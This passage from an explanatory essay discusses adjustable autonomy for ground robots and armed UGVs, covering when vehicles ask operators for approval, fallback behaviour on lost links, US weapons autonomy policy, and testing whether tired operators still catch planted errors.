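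They tested the method in simulation, where a delivery robot had to cross a campus with road crossings and coloured doors whose colours meant different things in different buildings. At first it could pass an obstacle only with a person's approval or under manual control. On its first trip, it asked for approval for 46 percent of its actions. By the 150th trip it asked for none, doing 87.5 percent of its actions alone and leaving the rest to a person. Learning this took about 275 responses from the person. When the start and destination varied, the robot needed about 450 trips and 375 responses to find the best level of autonomy almost everywhere on the campus. The responses added no work for the person, because they all came from help the robot needed anyway.

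In another simulation, a car had to pass an obstruction by driving into the oncoming lane. It could wait for approval before pulling out, but once in the lane it could no longer stop safely, so it kept going under supervision and relied on the person to override it. A UGV crossing an open field or a narrow bridge is in much the same position, so it should ask for approval before it starts across, while it can still wait.

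The method depends heavily on the operator. "Competence" here means the most efficient level of autonomy given how the operator responds, so a vehicle whose operator underrates it will keep asking for approval. Carelessness is more dangerous, because an operator who approves everything at four in the morning teaches the vehicle that its questions are unnecessary, and may then approve its request for more freedom as well. Basich and colleagues assume that people answer the same question in the same way nearly every time. As a safeguard, a unit could let only a rested second person grant more autonomy, after checking the mission log to see how the actions it proposed turned out once approved.

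The vehicle must also be able to detect the conditions that determine the operator's answers. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can push doors open but not pull them, and cannot tell which kind of door it is facing. Correct approvals then look random to it, so it stays cautious. A UGV that cannot distinguish a firm verge from a soaked one would have the same difficulty. Shelling can also change a track overnight, whereas campus doors stay the same, so a front-line vehicle would have to keep discarding what it had learned.

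### When nobody answers

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe considered what software should do when people do not reply. They had built software assistants that rescheduled meetings for their research group in California. In an early version, an assistant asked its user what to do and acted alone if the user did not answer by a deadline. One assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting after its user did not answer in time. Another postponed a meeting nearly 50 times, by five minutes each time.

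They replaced the single deadline with a **transfer-of-control plan**, a sequence that sets who holds the decision, for how long, and what happens next. The plan can pass the decision to another person or back to the software. It can also give the user longer to reply, for example by postponing the meeting once. The software works out the best sequence from how likely each person is to answer as time passes, how good their decision would be, and how much harm the delay would do.

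A UGV could use similar plans. In this invented example, the operator answers after 30 seconds in 80 percent of cases and is otherwise busy for 20 minutes. A second operator answers one minute after being called but, knowing less about the scene, errs 2 percent of the time. Reversing into cover costs 1 unit, and each minute there costs only 0.1. The other numbers are as before. The average total costs are:

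| Plan | Error costs 100 | Error costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide alone at once | 4.0 | 40.0 |
| Ask, and wait however long it takes | 5.4 | 14.4 |
| Ask, wait one minute, then decide alone | 2.2 | 16.6 |
| Ask, wait one minute, then call the second operator | 2.0 | 12.8 |
| Ask, wait one minute, then take cover and keep waiting | 2.2 | 11.2 |

If the possible error is the less serious one, waiting indefinitely for an answer is worse than not asking at all, but any plan that limits the vehicle's exposed wait to a minute or two roughly halves the loss. If it is the more serious one, the vehicle should not fall back on its own judgement, and the best plan is to gain more time for a person to answer.

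After a minute of silence in this example, the operator is certainly busy. The vehicle should choose its next step based on the remaining wait, not the minute already lost. The best plan therefore depends on how an operator's response times vary, which a unit can measure from its own records.

### Stopping, retreating or carrying on

When contact is lost altogether, the vehicle has to follow a default that somebody chose beforehand. The usual options all fail in some circumstances:

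| Default | Works well when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The vehicle is in cover and its load can wait | Drones can see it, it blocks the track, or it carries a casualty |
| Retreat along its own tracks | It has just driven that ground, and the link worked there | It cannot turn round, or the enemy has mined or is watching the track |
| Continue the last order | The software can drive the route and knows its position | The order is out of date, or the next step needs a person |
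| Call another operator | The first operator is busy or asleep | The link is down for everyone |

Stopping is not safe everywhere, as a 12-hour evacuation near Pokrovsk in March 2026 shows. A ground robot called a Bizon carried a wounded soldier along a route that, Bidochko writes, commanders judged too heavily mined and exposed for a conventional vehicle. The robot averaged only 2 km/h and briefly lost communications, but the soldier survived.

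If a Bizon loses contact on the way out, with nobody aboard, stopping risks only the machine. Stopping on the way back would leave a wounded person lying in the open until the jamming ends, and soldiers sent to fetch that person could be killed. CEPA describes a case in which a drone killed the driver of an armoured vehicle sent for one casualty, and later attempts to reach the same soldier left six more people injured.

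Continuing along a mined route is also dangerous. But on the way back, the vehicle can retreat and continue its mission at the same time by following its outbound tracks, where the ground is least likely to hide an old mine.

If a vehicle loses contact with its operator, it is much better able to continue if it can drive itself than if only a person can drive it, in which case it has no real choice but to stop. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* reports that soldiers in the Lava regiment say their autonomous system helps a robot keep working when communications or Starlink fail.

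Software can't resolve every stop. UA.News' *In the Kharkiv region, two ground robots helped evacuate a wounded soldier* describes how a robot called Gimli got stuck in mud in an open field with a casualty aboard. The crew sent a smaller robot, Ardal, which pulled it free, and the whole operation took more than six hours. During an evacuation, having a recovery vehicle ready may matter more than the choice of default behavior.

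Setting the vehicle's default behavior separately for each leg of a mission makes sense. An outbound supply robot that loses contact might drive on to the next cover, wait ten minutes and then return. With a casualty aboard, it might continue to the handover point and stop only for people, obstacles or a suspected mine. An armed vehicle that loses contact can keep driving as ordered, but it should no longer have permission to choose new targets.

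### What the US directive on weapons requires

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version, so what follows describes the 2023 text.

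The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person can stop, so the person is on the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, so the person is in the loop. According to Just Security, a US website on national security law, people routinely confuse these terms, which can lead to dangerous oversights when forces use the weapons.

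The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", with the appropriate level depending on the circumstances. It does not require a person to approve each engagement. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision in 2023, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". DARPA's RACER trial at Fort Knox, in which a person approved every shot, was therefore stricter than the directive requires.

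The directive does require developers to test the weapons, and people must be able to intervene if one starts to behave in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Garamone (2023) writes in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that whoever authorises or operates a weapon must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war and the rules of engagement. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end the engagement or get further input from its operator.

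The 2012 version also barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle from picking new targets on its own if communications failed. The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that the directive listed degraded communications among the causes of unintended engagements, along with human error, coding mistakes and cyber attacks.

Congress may make part of this binding. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the "appropriate levels" wording into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A week after the president's order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns that a rapid update could shorten testing or limit operators' ability to exercise judgement. US allies use similarly open wording. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and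 NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

### Should a person approve every engagement?

Supporters of having a person approve each shot point out that a shot cannot be undone. A person may notice that a soldier is trying to surrender, or that the figure beside a truck is a farmer, when the software has only learned to recognise trucks. Approval also makes clear who is responsible for the decision. And it limits the spread of an error, because a fault in the software may affect every vehicle that runs it. *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues for building human control into the weapons themselves because better definitions alone will not protect anyone.

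Opponents of requiring approval for every shot argue that it is too slow and vulnerable to jamming. An attack drone flying at 100 km/h covers 200 metres in about seven seconds. If the operator needs two seconds to notice a request and three to judge the picture, and the link adds half a second, the gun has less than two seconds left to aim and fire. An operator who is busy with another vehicle will not answer in time. An enemy can also disarm a weapon that needs approval for every shot by jamming the link. This matters more as armed robots operate further from their crews. Bidochko reports that in July 2026 a Ukrainian sea drone landed a robot with a machine gun and AI-assisted targeting on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot engaged targets.

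In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a middle course that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects cannot be predicted well enough, and limit the targets, area and duration of use for the rest. An armed UGV could then fire at incoming drones by itself within a set sector and time, but a person would have to approve every shot at a soldier or a crewed vehicle. This division fits the table of decisions above, because shooting at a drone cannot wait and a mistake usually destroys only a drone, although stray rounds can still hit people.

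A person who approves only the final shot can also come in too late, after software has narrowed the choice of targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as part of the weapon. An operator shown one picture chosen from hundreds of detections can reject that target but has no control over what the software left out or ranked lower.

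### Is a tired operator's approval a real check?

Having a person in the loop did not prevent a fatal error in March 2003, when a US Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile, and its operators accepted the classification and fired. This looks more like automation bias than fatigue, but a tired operator is even less likely to catch such a mistake.

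Approval rates are a poor measure of how carefully people check. Suppose the vehicle that errs 4 percent of the time makes 1,000 requests, 40 of them wrong. An alert operator who rejects 30 of the 40 and no good ones approves 97 percent of all requests. A tired one who rejects only four of the 40 and no good ones approves 99.6 percent. The two rates are close, but the alert operator lets 10 errors through and the tired one lets through 36. By the earlier calculation, it would be worth waiting only 24 seconds for the tired operator's answer.

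To tell them apart, the unit should plant wrong requests in exercises, with the weapons disabled, and count how many the operator rejects. The planted targets could include a friendly vehicle or a civilian. The unit should also count the good requests that the operator turns down, so that nobody scores well by refusing everything. It should then compare results from the start and end of a shift, and from rested operators and those short of sleep.

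Estimating how often an operator rejects planted errors takes many cases. If an operator rejects 15 of 20, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 51 to 91 percent. With 75 of 100, it narrows to between 65 and 83 percent. A unit would probably have to pool results from several operators and many nights to get enough cases.

Planted errors and approval times can also show what the operator's judgement adds. If people reject far more planted errors when the software's recommendation is hidden, seeing the recommendation strongly influences their decisions. An operator who approves a target half a second after the picture appears cannot have studied it much. The picture must also show what the operator needs to see. With cropped images like those at Fort Knox, even a rested operator cannot see a child standing outside the crop and reject the target for that reason.

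Direct evidence about tired operators who approve weapon use is scarce. The sleep research described earlier suggests that they would mostly suffer lapses, which are less dangerous if the system holds fire until someone approves. Waiting for approval does not protect against an operator who presses "approve" out of habit. Asking the operator to mark the weapon or vehicle visible in the picture would make it harder to approve out of habit, but would add a few seconds.

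Armies would also have to keep monitoring a system after it enters service, because otherwise nobody would learn that operators had stopped rejecting bad requests. Some armies may not do this. When the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

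### Civil rules for remote drivers

A 2021 German law on driverless vehicles separates approving a manoeuvre from driving. When a vehicle cannot continue by itself, it proposes manoeuvres, which a "technical supervisor" has to assess. The supervisor must also be able to switch off the automation, but does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must stop in the safest place it can reach and turn on its hazard lights. Stopping is a sensible default on a road where other drivers will go round the vehicle.

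A separate German ordinance has allowed remote driving on public roads with a permit since December 2025, for an initial five years. Someone who steers remotely counts as the driver and has a driver's duties, so they must attend to one vehicle continuously.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for the licensing of companies that run vehicles with no responsible person aboard. In separate advice on remote driving in 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended that remote drivers should not be prosecuted for faults beyond their control, such as a failed connection, and that the company should answer for those instead. This is fairer than making a single operator answer for a company's staffing and equipment, and it gives the company a reason to invest in both.

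The rules on workload are much less developed. The German law sets no maximum number of vehicles per technical supervisor. European drivers' hours rules, written for people in the cab, let a lorry driver go four and a half hours before a 45-minute break is due, but Mackworth's watchers had begun to miss more signals after half an hour.
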